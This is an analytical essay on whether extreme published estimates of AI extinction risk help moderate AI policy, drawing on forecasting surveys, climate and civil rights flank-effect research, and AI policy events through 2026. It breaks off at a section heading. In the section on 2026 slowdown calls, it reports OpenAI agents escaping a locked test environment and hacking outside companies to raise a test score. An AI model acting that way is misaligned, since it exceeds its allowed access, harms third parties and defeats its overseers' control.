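Informed people may barely change their estimates after hearing from those who disagree. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists in various threats to humanity discussed the risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group materially changed the other's mind.

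These estimates were far below 99%, so the tournament didn't test extreme ones. Its format may also partly explain its results. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, former participants complained of hastily written notes, slow replies and strong team identities. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. People with very high estimates may not realise how far they are from what their audience will accept.

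### The Harvard survey

Newcomers to the subject may change their minds more easily. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard presenting the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin of the university's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compared the answers 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

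The median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but the change looks larger than it was because these figures are the midpoints of two answer brackets, 40–60% and 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents stayed in the same bracket.

Most of the changes in estimates came from people who knew less about the subject. Among the 15 who had heard or read only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them, though two people are too few to establish a trend. All the familiarity groups started with similar estimates, so being near the top of the scale already does not explain why the experts didn't raise theirs.

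The survey had no control group, and its respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. Even if the event caused the whole rise, the result is not evidence of anchoring, because an hour of argument can persuade people even when no number is given.

People's estimates before the talk did not significantly predict whose would change. This is slight evidence against a strict reading of social judgement theory, which would predict more resistance from those who had started low. But 93% of the group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the talk was probably within nearly everyone's latitude of acceptance.

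### Percentages and odds

The way a survey asks for an estimate can change the answer far more than anything in these examples. Alongside its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the institute later asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", the median answer was 1 in 30 million.

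2% ÷ (1 / 30,000,000) = 600,000

The second estimate was lower by a factor of 600,000. By comparison, the listener's estimate that moved from 5% to 14.4% rose by a factor of about three. Estimates of extinction from any cause fell by a similar factor to the first, from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The follow-up switched from percentages to odds and also showed people ten examples of probabilities before they answered, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. These examples may have acted as very low anchors, and one commenter on the institute's announcement suspected that they mattered more than the switch to odds. Another suggested testing the two changes separately by giving some people the rare examples as percentages and others a list of common events as odds. Whatever the cause,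 most of these people evidently had no settled number in mind.

AI researchers seem steadier, though no one gave them the same pair of questions. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, their median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These answers weren't entirely consistent, because the higher median came from a question about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, which is only one of the ways AI advances could cause either outcome. One route to a disaster can't be more probable than the disaster itself, although the two medians came from different people.

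The format of an estimate also affects how people compare it with another speaker's. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think a 1-in-700 chance is higher than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the bigger number, and suggests giving the same figure in several formats. If the contrast depends on both estimates using the same scale, a moderate who says "10%" may benefit more from someone else's "99%" than one who says "one in ten".

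None of these studies used p(doom) figures to test for contrast. The Harvard survey, for example, did not measure the audience's opinion of anyone with a lower estimate than Soares's. In a direct test, everyone would read the same article, in which a researcher estimates the risk at 10% and asks for a testing law, but half of them would see a 99% estimate first. Participants would need to say separately how reasonable the researcher seems, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether they support the law. Because percentage estimates are so unstable, participants should also say in words how worried they are.

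### Choices and requests

Two other well-known effects might help moderates, but they apply more naturally to what radicals demand than to the probabilities they publish.

The first is the compromise effect, which the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described in 1989. An option becomes more popular when it is in the middle of the available choices. In a later experiment by Simonson and Tversky, people divided evenly between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240. When a third camera at about $470 was available, 57% chose the middle one and 22% the cheapest. A middle option is easy to justify because it avoids both the worst quality and the highest price.

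A legislature faces a similar choice when its options are no law, a testing law and a ban. Deciding what to believe about AI is different, because being in the middle is no evidence that an estimate is true. And someone who averaged 1% and 99% would get 50%, far above the moderate's 10%.

The second effect is the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students to accompany a group of juvenile delinquents on a trip to the zoo, and 17% agreed. Other students were first asked to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. They all refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. Cialdini proposed that the smaller request looks like a concession, and people feel they should make one in return.

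A listener cannot refuse a probability estimate, because it is not a request. A speaker who retreated from 99% to 10% would look confused, not generous, whereas a campaigner who gives up a demand for a ban and asks for mandatory testing has made a real concession. But in another of Cialdini's experiments, making a larger request first gave no advantage when a different person made the smaller one. The technique might therefore work for an organisation that asks for a ban and settles for a testing law, but would do little for a separate moderate group that approaches a legislator who has already refused the radicals.

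## How extreme claims can bring moderate policies into debate

An extreme claim can affect legislators who never hear it. Journalists cover the claim because it is startling, and the coverage makes AI more prominent in the news and in people's minds. Editors and committee staff then look for policy responses. They may pass over a worldwide ban and take up a testing law that a think tank proposed years earlier. Unlike contrast and anchoring, which change how a person judges a speaker or a number, this mechanism changes which policies people discuss.

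Campaigners often describe the result as a shift in the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without seeming too extreme for office. Joseph Overton, who worked at a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s.

The range of policies politicians are willing to propose can change even when public opinion doesn't. If 60% of voters would favour licensing AI companies but no party has proposed it, one prominent bill can bring licensing into that range while support stays at 60%. Politicians may also spend months debating a ban that hardly anyone comes to favour. Researchers therefore can't infer a change in public opinion from the number of news stories or bills, or infer what politicians are willing to propose from an opinion poll.

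### Bill McKibben and fossil fuel divestment

The closest precedent for AI is a climate campaign that was radical in its ideas but damaged no property. In 2012 the American environmentalist Bill McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in Rolling Stone. His organisation, 350.org, urged universities to sell their fossil fuel shares. Other climate campaigners had mostly asked for limits on carbon across the economy, without singling out one industry for blame.

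Five years later, few institutions had sold their shares, and fossil fuel share prices had barely moved. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who study business and the environment, looked for an indirect effect on the public debate. They describe in The Conversation how they used software to analyse about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015. The articles came from 300 newspapers, according to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*.

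The analysis had three steps, which Roberts (2017), in *The McKibben effect*, sets out. The researchers first tracked mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment. They then examined how the demand for divestment became detached from the people who had made it, and finally looked for other changes in the debate. For this they drew a network map of the main actors and issues and scored how central each one was. The scores appear to be a standard measure called eigenvector centrality, in which an issue is central if it has strong links to other central issues:

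centrality of an issue = (1/λ) × sum of (strength of each link × centrality of the linked issue)

Here λ is a constant that keeps the scores consistent with one another. Two issues typically have a strong link when many articles mention both.

Until mid-2012, conservative and liberal issues were both moderately central, and divestment was at the edge of the network. Divestment and the liberal issues then rose together and dominated the network in 2013. They fell from late 2014 to mid-2015 but stayed above their earlier level. Scores for traditionally liberal issues rose by an average of 97%, and the score for the carbon tax rose by 134%. Severe weather and carbon pollution also moved towards the centre.

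Some of McKibben's message spread in a milder form. He had argued that companies could never safely burn most of their fossil fuel reserves. Business publications such as The Economist and Bloomberg recast this as a problem of "stranded assets", investments that could lose their value. Investors could worry about that without thinking that oil companies were wicked. The governor of the Bank of England also took up the issue.

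The study is good evidence that liberal climate policies got more attention, but weaker evidence that McKibben was the reason. Hurricane Sandy hit the American east coast in October 2012, just as the rise was beginning, and would have raised the score for severe weather whatever McKibben did. The measure is also biased towards finding a flank effect. If articles on divestment often mention a carbon tax, the tax becomes more central as divestment does, even if those articles attack it.

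Centrality also does not measure effects on political coalitions. The Breakthrough Institute's *Climate of Extremes* warned that the strategies of McKibben and his allies risked deepening polarisation, dividing moderates from liberals and alienating labour unions. A carbon tax could become more prominent in the news even as it became harder to pass, and Congress passed none in those years.

### Why anti-capitalism had less effect

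Schifeling and Hoffman compared the campaign with Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism for climate change. In their data, her calls to "shred capitalism" affected the debate far less. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that a radical idea has to be close enough to mainstream views for others to translate it into their own terms. Bankers could turn "leave it in the ground" into advice about risk, but they couldn't do the same with an attack on capitalism.

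This explanation is plausible but rests on one comparison. 350.org also had students campaigning at many universities, while Klein's contribution was a single book. The book came out in September 2014, just before the slump in coverage of divestment and liberal climate issues, and the data ended the following year. Schifeling and Hoffman thought it might be too early to tell.

The claim that AI will kill everyone is hard to translate into a smaller one. An insurer can price a 2% chance of a costly accident, but not extinction. The Center for AI Safety's statement made the idea of AI causing extinction more familiar by placing it alongside pandemics and nuclear war, risks that governments already have departments for.

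### A trial with news about British protests

Experiments can separate the effect of coverage from the effect of hurricanes. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protests over two years. The study drew 100 of these at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen, and showed each to about 26 people. It then compared the 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read nothing.

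| Outcome | No article | After one article |
|---|---|---|
| Names the environment as a top problem facing the UK | 13% | 26% |
| Supports three environmental policies on average | 47% | 50% |
| Agrees "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | 49% |

The reported changes are interpreted here as percentage points because smaller changes in salience and identity would have been within the margin of error for groups of this size. The trial found no measurable change in people's concern about climate change or their intentions to act. The environment became more salient, meaning that people thought of it more readily, but their opinions about it did not measurably change.

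The gain in policy support is the least certain of the three results. A simple comparison of these two groups has a margin of error of about four points, which is larger than the three-point gain. The researchers nevertheless report the gain as outside the margin of error, so their analysis presumably used more detailed data than these percentages. They call the results preliminary.

The doubling in salience is also weak evidence about radicals in particular, because the comparison group read nothing. An article about a new wind farm might have reminded people of the environment just as well. Vandeweerdt and her collaborators suspect that environmentalist identity fell because readers thought "I'm not like these environmentalists," not because they cared less about the environment. If something similar happened with AI, a reader might come to support a testing law but become less willing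 to join the people who campaign for it.

### The letters and essay of 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause on developing anything more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and by mid-April it had over 26,000 signatories, according to TNW's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast*.

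Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In his TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he gave no percentage but wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted governments to agree to shut down all the large computer clusters used to train AI, limit the computing power anyone could use and lower that limit over time. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, other countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

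Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal attracted much of the attention. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than a nuclear war that his proposals might cause.

The essay reached the White House within a day or so. At a briefing on 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a "comprehensive process" for dealing with AI risks. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's line about everyone dying and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". The transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?"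 She again referred him to the process and the blueprint.

Yudkowsky therefore got coverage in a place where few people had ever discussed human extinction by AI. But Jean-Pierre had answered the milder letter seriously before anyone mentioned the essay, and she was no more forthcoming afterwards.

Members of the LessWrong forum welcomed the sudden attention in *Widening Overton Window*, an open thread on how to use it. One saw a chance for "real conversation" that might not last, as with the early debate on Covid-19. Another feared that discussion would turn into tribal warfare between people who wanted to slow AI down and those who wanted to speed it up.

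In April, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the EU's AI Act responded to the pause letter with *A call to action on very powerful AI*. They shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". Rather than ask for a pause, they promised rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and called for a global summit on AI. At the end of May, the heads of the leading laboratories signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November.

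### Was it ChatGPT?

In this sequence, milder demands followed a drastic one, which looks like a flank effect. But ChatGPT came before all of them, and millions of people were using it by the time the pause letter appeared.

Extinction was already in the news before the letter made headlines. About a week earlier, on 23 March 2023, Akash (2023), in *The Overton Window widens*, listed recent articles on AI risk from The New York Times, TIME, NBC and Vox to reassure people who feared that the subject was too weird to mention. Akash also cited a poll in which 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, had called for a dedicated AI agency in The New York Times in January.

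Some moderate policies are older than ChatGPT. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. EU governments added general-purpose AI to their version of the Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for the change to be a response to it. The pause letter came later, so it can't have put these policies on the agenda, though it may have sped up their adoption.

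The Brussels statement is the best evidence that it did. Its signatories named the letter, called parts of it alarmist and asked for something milder, as the mechanism predicts. But they mentioned the letter only after explaining that "widespread public access to powerful AI" and rapid improvements in it had prompted them to reconsider their work. In Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation*, one signatory, Dragoş Tudorache, called the letter "unnecessarily alarmist" but "another signal" that the issue needed serious political attention, wording that suggests he had seen such signals before.

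Their statement also doesn't mention Yudkowsky. The letter they were answering asked for far less than he did, and it proposed moderate measures such as auditing and a dedicated regulator besides the pause. So even if the letter caused the call for a summit, this would be poor evidence that extreme estimates were influential.

The essay also did not have to persuade the laboratory heads that AI might be dangerous. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Several signatories of the extinction statement had held their belief for years, and the statement made it public and respectable. That would be a shift in the Overton window, but the essay may have contributed little to it.

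Warnings alone had also had little effect. Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that AI could end mankind, and someone who co-wrote one of the TIME articles commented on Akash's list that nearly a decade of such warnings had not changed common understanding. ChatGPT was the main new factor in 2023. It probably drew most of the attention to the issue, and the pause letter gave politicians an occasion to respond.

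### The book and the call for a prohibition

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached a much larger audience with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. Both reviewers and safety researchers disagreed about the book. The Guardian's reviewer took the argument seriously, while New Scientist denied in its review's headline that AI was going to kill everyone.

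In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

The statement resembles the translation that Schifeling and Hoffman found in the climate debate. It contained no estimate of the risk and asked for evidence of safety first, as regulators do with a new drug, so someone who put the risk at 5%, far below Soares's estimate, could sign it. But the book had been out for only about five weeks, and the institute had campaigned for a pause two years earlier, so it may well have published the statement even without the book.

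In this case, the policy that gained a hearing was radical. A prohibition with famous supporters might make a disclosure law look moderate, but legislators were already working on such laws. On 13 September 2025, three days before the book came out, California's legislature passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Did alarm advertise AI?

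Attention could also help the people the radicals want to stop. Anyone who warns that AI could kill everyone is also claiming that AI could become immensely powerful, and a listener may accept the claim about power and ignore the warning.

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), an article in the political magazine Palladium, argues that this has already happened. Peter Thiel, who donated to Yudkowsky's institute, met a founder of DeepMind at one of the institute's events and became DeepMind's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the cause, also invested early. Musk and Ilya Sutskever attended a Future of Life Institute conference, signed an open letter on AI safety, and within months helped found OpenAI. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, citing ideas about AI safety. Landau-Taylor says he raised the danger of an arms race with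 leading figures in the movement in 2013, and that they agreed it was plausible but gave no argument that the benefits would outweigh it.

Altman supported part of this account in February 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up progress towards human-level AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reasons to tease a critic, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he was also in a position to know why it was started.

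Landau-Taylor expects governments to react in the same way. If campaigners persuade the American government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, he thinks the government will develop it for military purposes instead of halting it through regulation. For moderates, a testing law would do little to make up for that.

The historical claim is better supported than the forecast. The personal connections are real, but Google had a deep learning team before it bought DeepMind, and the technology became profitable enough to attract investors who had never heard of Yudkowsky. Without the warnings, different companies might have led the field and started a few years later.

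Readers raised other objections on LessWrong, where one of them had posted part of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. Landau-Taylor treats a slowdown as a way to wait for better governments, but several commenters wanted to use the time for technical safety research, which accumulates whoever is in office. One pointed out that most AI policy organisations weren't seeking a pause and worked on transparency, safety research and international agreements. Another argued that government interest could help safety more than it would help AI development, because about $0.1 billion was being spent on safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, so safety spending had far more room to grow.

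A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that the movement had helped to start an arms race but still wanted to slow the race down. The commenter reasoned that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters before a fatal one, and that slower development would leave more time to learn from them.

Even if Landau-Taylor is right about the past, his argument is no stronger against extreme estimates than against moderate ones. The donors and founders in his history were responding to the idea that superintelligence was possible and dangerous, and someone who puts the risk at 10% spreads that idea as well as someone who puts it at 99%. Investors also had more to learn from warnings in 2013, when few of them took human-level AI seriously, than they have had since ChatGPT's release.

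## How officials and funders respond to radicals

Radicals can also help moderates through bargaining. If protests, strikes or threats put an official under pressure to act, the official may look for somebody to settle with. Moderates ask for less and are more acceptable partners, so they get the deal. This can happen without any change in public opinion or in what the official believes about the problem.

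Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, turned this idea into a game about internet privacy. A confrontational activist group called Stryker threatens two companies with a hacking campaign unless they protect their users' privacy. A cooperative group, PrivacyPlus, can work with only one of the companies and shields that company from the attack. The companies therefore compete for its endorsement by offering better privacy.

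In an online experiment, people playing the companies offered the moderate group, PrivacyPlus, more when the radical group, Stryker, threatened greater harm. Players also moved money from PrivacyPlus to Stryker, since a stronger threat brought better offers. Baron and colleagues used the experiment to calibrate their model, not to test the theory. In the game, PrivacyPlus can also guarantee protection from Stryker, which moderates may be unable to do in politics. For example, campaigners for an AI testing law can't promise a senator that Eliezer Yudkowsky will stop asking for a shutdown.

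### Donors and Congress in the civil rights era

The best-known evidence for the mechanism comes from *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, in which Haines argued that growing black radicalism made mainstream organisations more successful. He measured success mainly by their outside income from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government.

*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) lists the seven organisations studied, from the most moderate to the most radical: the National Urban League, the NAACP, the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income grew dramatically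 in the 1960s. SNCC's and CORE's income generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that donors had responded to the radicals by giving money to the moderates.

Morgan objects that 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing. Much of this gap arose because SCLC and CORE refused to release their complete records. The figures for moderate groups such as the NAACP were thorough, so the moderates' gains are better documented than the radicals' losses.

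The cause of those gains is less certain. They began three years before students founded SNCC, so something else must have started them, perhaps publicity from the Montgomery bus boycott. Later gifts had other possible causes too. Grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% of the Ford Foundation's domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. These were years of riots and growing militancy, which fits Haines's argument, but the foundation also had new leaders and a staff who increasingly wanted to fund racial justice.

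Haines interpreted the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 in the same way. Congress passed them during what he called an "unprecedented racial crisis", when many black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual, legal methods. The laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, such as integrated schools and protected voting rights. Haines inferred that officials who had to choose between moderate and radical demands chose the moderate ones.

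The dates support only part of this argument. Morgan names the Black Panthers among the radical groups in Haines's account of the legislation, but the Panthers formed in October 1966, after both laws had passed. The Watts riot in Los Angeles began five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act. The argument has to rest on earlier pressure, such as the mass demonstrations and unrest in Birmingham in 1963. Morgan also found it unclear how Haines had chosen his seven organisations, which included neither the Panthers nor the Black Muslims.

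Early victories by moderates can also produce radicals, because supporters may come to expect more, lose patience and form a more militant group. The moderates' success and the growth of radicals would then appear together even if the radicals had contributed nothing to that success.

### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock point out that most evidence for positive flank effects comes from studies of single movements, often American ones. They cite William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups between 1800 and 1945, in which less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant one was present.

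Chenoweth and Schock studied 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. They recorded whether an armed group was active at the same time, and counted partial successes as failures.

| Armed group | Campaigns | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Any | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| From within the movement | 29 | 12 (41%) |
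| Separate from the movement | 19 | 10 (53%) |

Campaigns with an armed flank succeeded less often, by about 15 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 19 points, so the data are compatible with anything from serious harm to a small benefit. There was still no significant effect after controlling for factors such as democracy and population.

In countries of the same population, peaceful campaigns drew about 50,000 people on average when an armed group was active and about 100,000 when none was. Larger campaigns were more likely to win. Violence may have frightened people away, but Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that people may also take up arms because a peaceful campaign is attracting too little support.

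A later study, *Better the Devil You Know?* (Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch, 2019), examined terrorism during nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006. It found that campaigns with a hierarchy and a central leadership were more likely to make substantial gains when fringe groups carried out attacks. The proposed reason is that a government will concede to moderates as a lesser evil if the moderates' leaders can stop supporters from drifting towards violence.

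In one example, Thai prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra called new elections in February 2006, after mass protests and several attacks. He said intelligence reports of people infiltrating the protests to start violence had influenced his decision. In Sri Lanka, by contrast, the moderate Tamil movement was too weak to contain its radicals, and the Tamil Tigers displaced it.

Extreme estimates of AI risk are not armed attacks, and AI safety has no central leadership that could restrain its radicals in return for a testing law.

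### Gains and losses for both sides

Radicals can gain or lose along with the moderates. The political scientist Devashree Gupta set out the four combinations in a 2002 conference paper on nationalist movements:

| | Moderates gain | Moderates lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Radicals gain** | The whole movement grows stronger | The movement becomes more radical (negative flank effect) |
| **Radicals lose** | Moderates win limited concessions (positive flank effect) | The whole movement grows weaker |

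Haines's funding data for the years after 1965 belong in the lower left cell because SNCC and CORE lost income while moderate groups prospered. Gupta uses "positive" more narrowly than usual, since the usual sense also covers cases where the radicals gain.

In her model, the moderates first decide whether to distinguish themselves clearly from the radicals, and officials then decide whether to make concessions. A concession benefits only the moderates if they have distinguished themselves, and strengthens the whole movement if they have not. Strong officials who refuse to concede can suppress both factions. When weak officials refuse, they help the radicals if the factions are separate and the whole movement if they are not.

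Writers on the subject think several conditions favour a positive effect, including clear separation between moderates and radicals. In *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015), McCammon, Bergner and Arch found that open conflict within the Texas women's movement helped activists who wanted an equal rights amendment, because moderates could distance themselves from radicals and appeal to politicians. Momentum should also help, since a government that already expects change has less reason to resist a modest reform. Low polarisation matters because organised opponents can use the radicals to discredit everyone else.

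The conference paper *Strength in Weakness* adds that weak radical flanks help more than strong ones, which tend to damage a movement's credibility and provoke a backlash. This conflicts somewhat with the bargaining explanation, because weak radicals can't do much to punish inaction. They may help mainly by making moderates look reasonable in comparison.

### When a moderate law becomes the best choice

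Suppose an official can do nothing, pass a testing law or halt AI development, and wants the least political damage. If the official does nothing, moderate campaigners cause 3 units of damage. The law causes 5 units, mostly through company opposition, and satisfies the moderates. A halt causes 20 units and satisfies every campaigner.

Without radicals, the official does nothing, because 3 is less than 5. Now let radicals add pressure *r*, and suppose that passing the law removes half of it:

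cost of inaction = 3 + r

cost of the law = 5 + r/2

cost of a halt = 20

The law is the best choice when *r* is between 4 and 30. Inaction is better at lower values, and a halt is better at higher ones.

| Radical pressure | Inaction | Testing law | Halt | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 20 | Inaction |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 20 | Inaction or law |
| 10 | 13 | 10 | 20 | Law |
| 30 | 33 | 20 | 20 | Law or halt |
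| 40 | 43 | 25 | 20 | Halt |

The numbers are invented, but the result depends on the law relieving enough of the radicals' pressure. If it removed only a tenth, the official would never choose it, and would instead do nothing until the pressure reached 17 and then order a halt. People who believe that a testing law leaves a 95% chance of extinction have little reason to campaign less after it passes, although the public and the press may lose interest in them.

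Polarisation can also increase the pressure needed from radicals. If opponents persuade people that testing is the first step towards a ban, the law's downside for the official might be 8 units instead of 5. Radicals would then have to add more than 10 units of pressure, instead of 4, before the official preferred the law to inaction.

### Can a probability put pressure on anyone?

In this example, a published p(doom) of 99% adds to *r* only if other people act on it, because publishing an estimate does not itself stop work, as a union can, or block a road, as demonstrators can.

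An official who believes the estimate will think that inaction is dangerous. But the estimate has then worked by persuasion, and a persuaded official might prefer halting AI development to passing a testing law. Voters and donors who believe the estimate could put real pressure on officials by threatening to withdraw their support, but this too would depend on changing opinions, and bargaining is supposed to work without that.

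Officials may also fear blame for ignoring a warning. Suppose the official in the example sees a 5% chance of a serious AI accident before the next election, and expects an ignored warning to cost 40 units if the accident happens:

0.05 × 40 = 2

If passing the law would avoid that blame, these 2 units are just enough to make the law as attractive as inaction, even without other pressure from radicals. But extinction would leave no voters to blame anyone, so a warning about an accident that most people would survive should worry a self-interested official more than a higher probability of extinction.

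Extreme estimates may have more influence on people who can put pressure on AI companies directly, such as the engineers who build AI. An engineer who thinks the work is likely to kill everyone may resign or organise colleagues, and the company has to respond even if its managers disagree.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

AI employees did organise in 2026, but this followed an incident at OpenAI. On 21 July, the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

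A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI also backed the effort in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

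In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. The essay appeared a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, and Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Elon Musk also responded favourably.

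*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. These details come from *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises the Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The column reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

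The plan goes well beyond testing and disclosure, but it counts as a moderate proposal because it would let development continue under conditions. There is little visible sign that extreme estimates drove the push for it. The first reason Amodei gave in September was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Altman was reacting to a security breach. Coxon's resignation is closer to radical pressure, though it put pressure on companies rather than the government.

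David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, opposed the proposals. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, instead of government approval. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit.

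In terms of the payoff example, Sacks still saw inaction as the least burdensome choice for the government. The companies had offered to bear some of the cost of slowing down, and he could accept their offer without a new law.

The bargaining mechanism also works only if officials find the moderates acceptable, and in 2026 the most prominent moderates ran the companies that the law would regulate. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argued that Trump was foolish to say no regulation was needed, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design the rules. In the conservative National Review, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside his company. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) had already reported in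 October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and increasingly saw them as a political liability.

A ban on new data centres would put more direct pressure on the companies. In July, Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* that the push for such a moratorium was "going mainstream" among House Democrats. A company that feared a ban might accept a testing law to avoid it. But people oppose data centres for many reasons besides the risk of extinction, including electricity prices, so such a deal would not by itself show that extreme estimates had worked.

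None of the officials quoted in this coverage said they had accepted a limited measure to avoid a halt. Sacks came closest to accepting one in October, when he wrote that some ideas in a safety bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable" if they applied only to true frontier companies. He objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His post, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), does not mention a halt. Officials have a reason not to disclose such motives, because admitting that pressure worked would invite more of it. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence against the mechanism, but nothing in the 2026 record confirms it.

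## How extreme estimates can discredit the wider case

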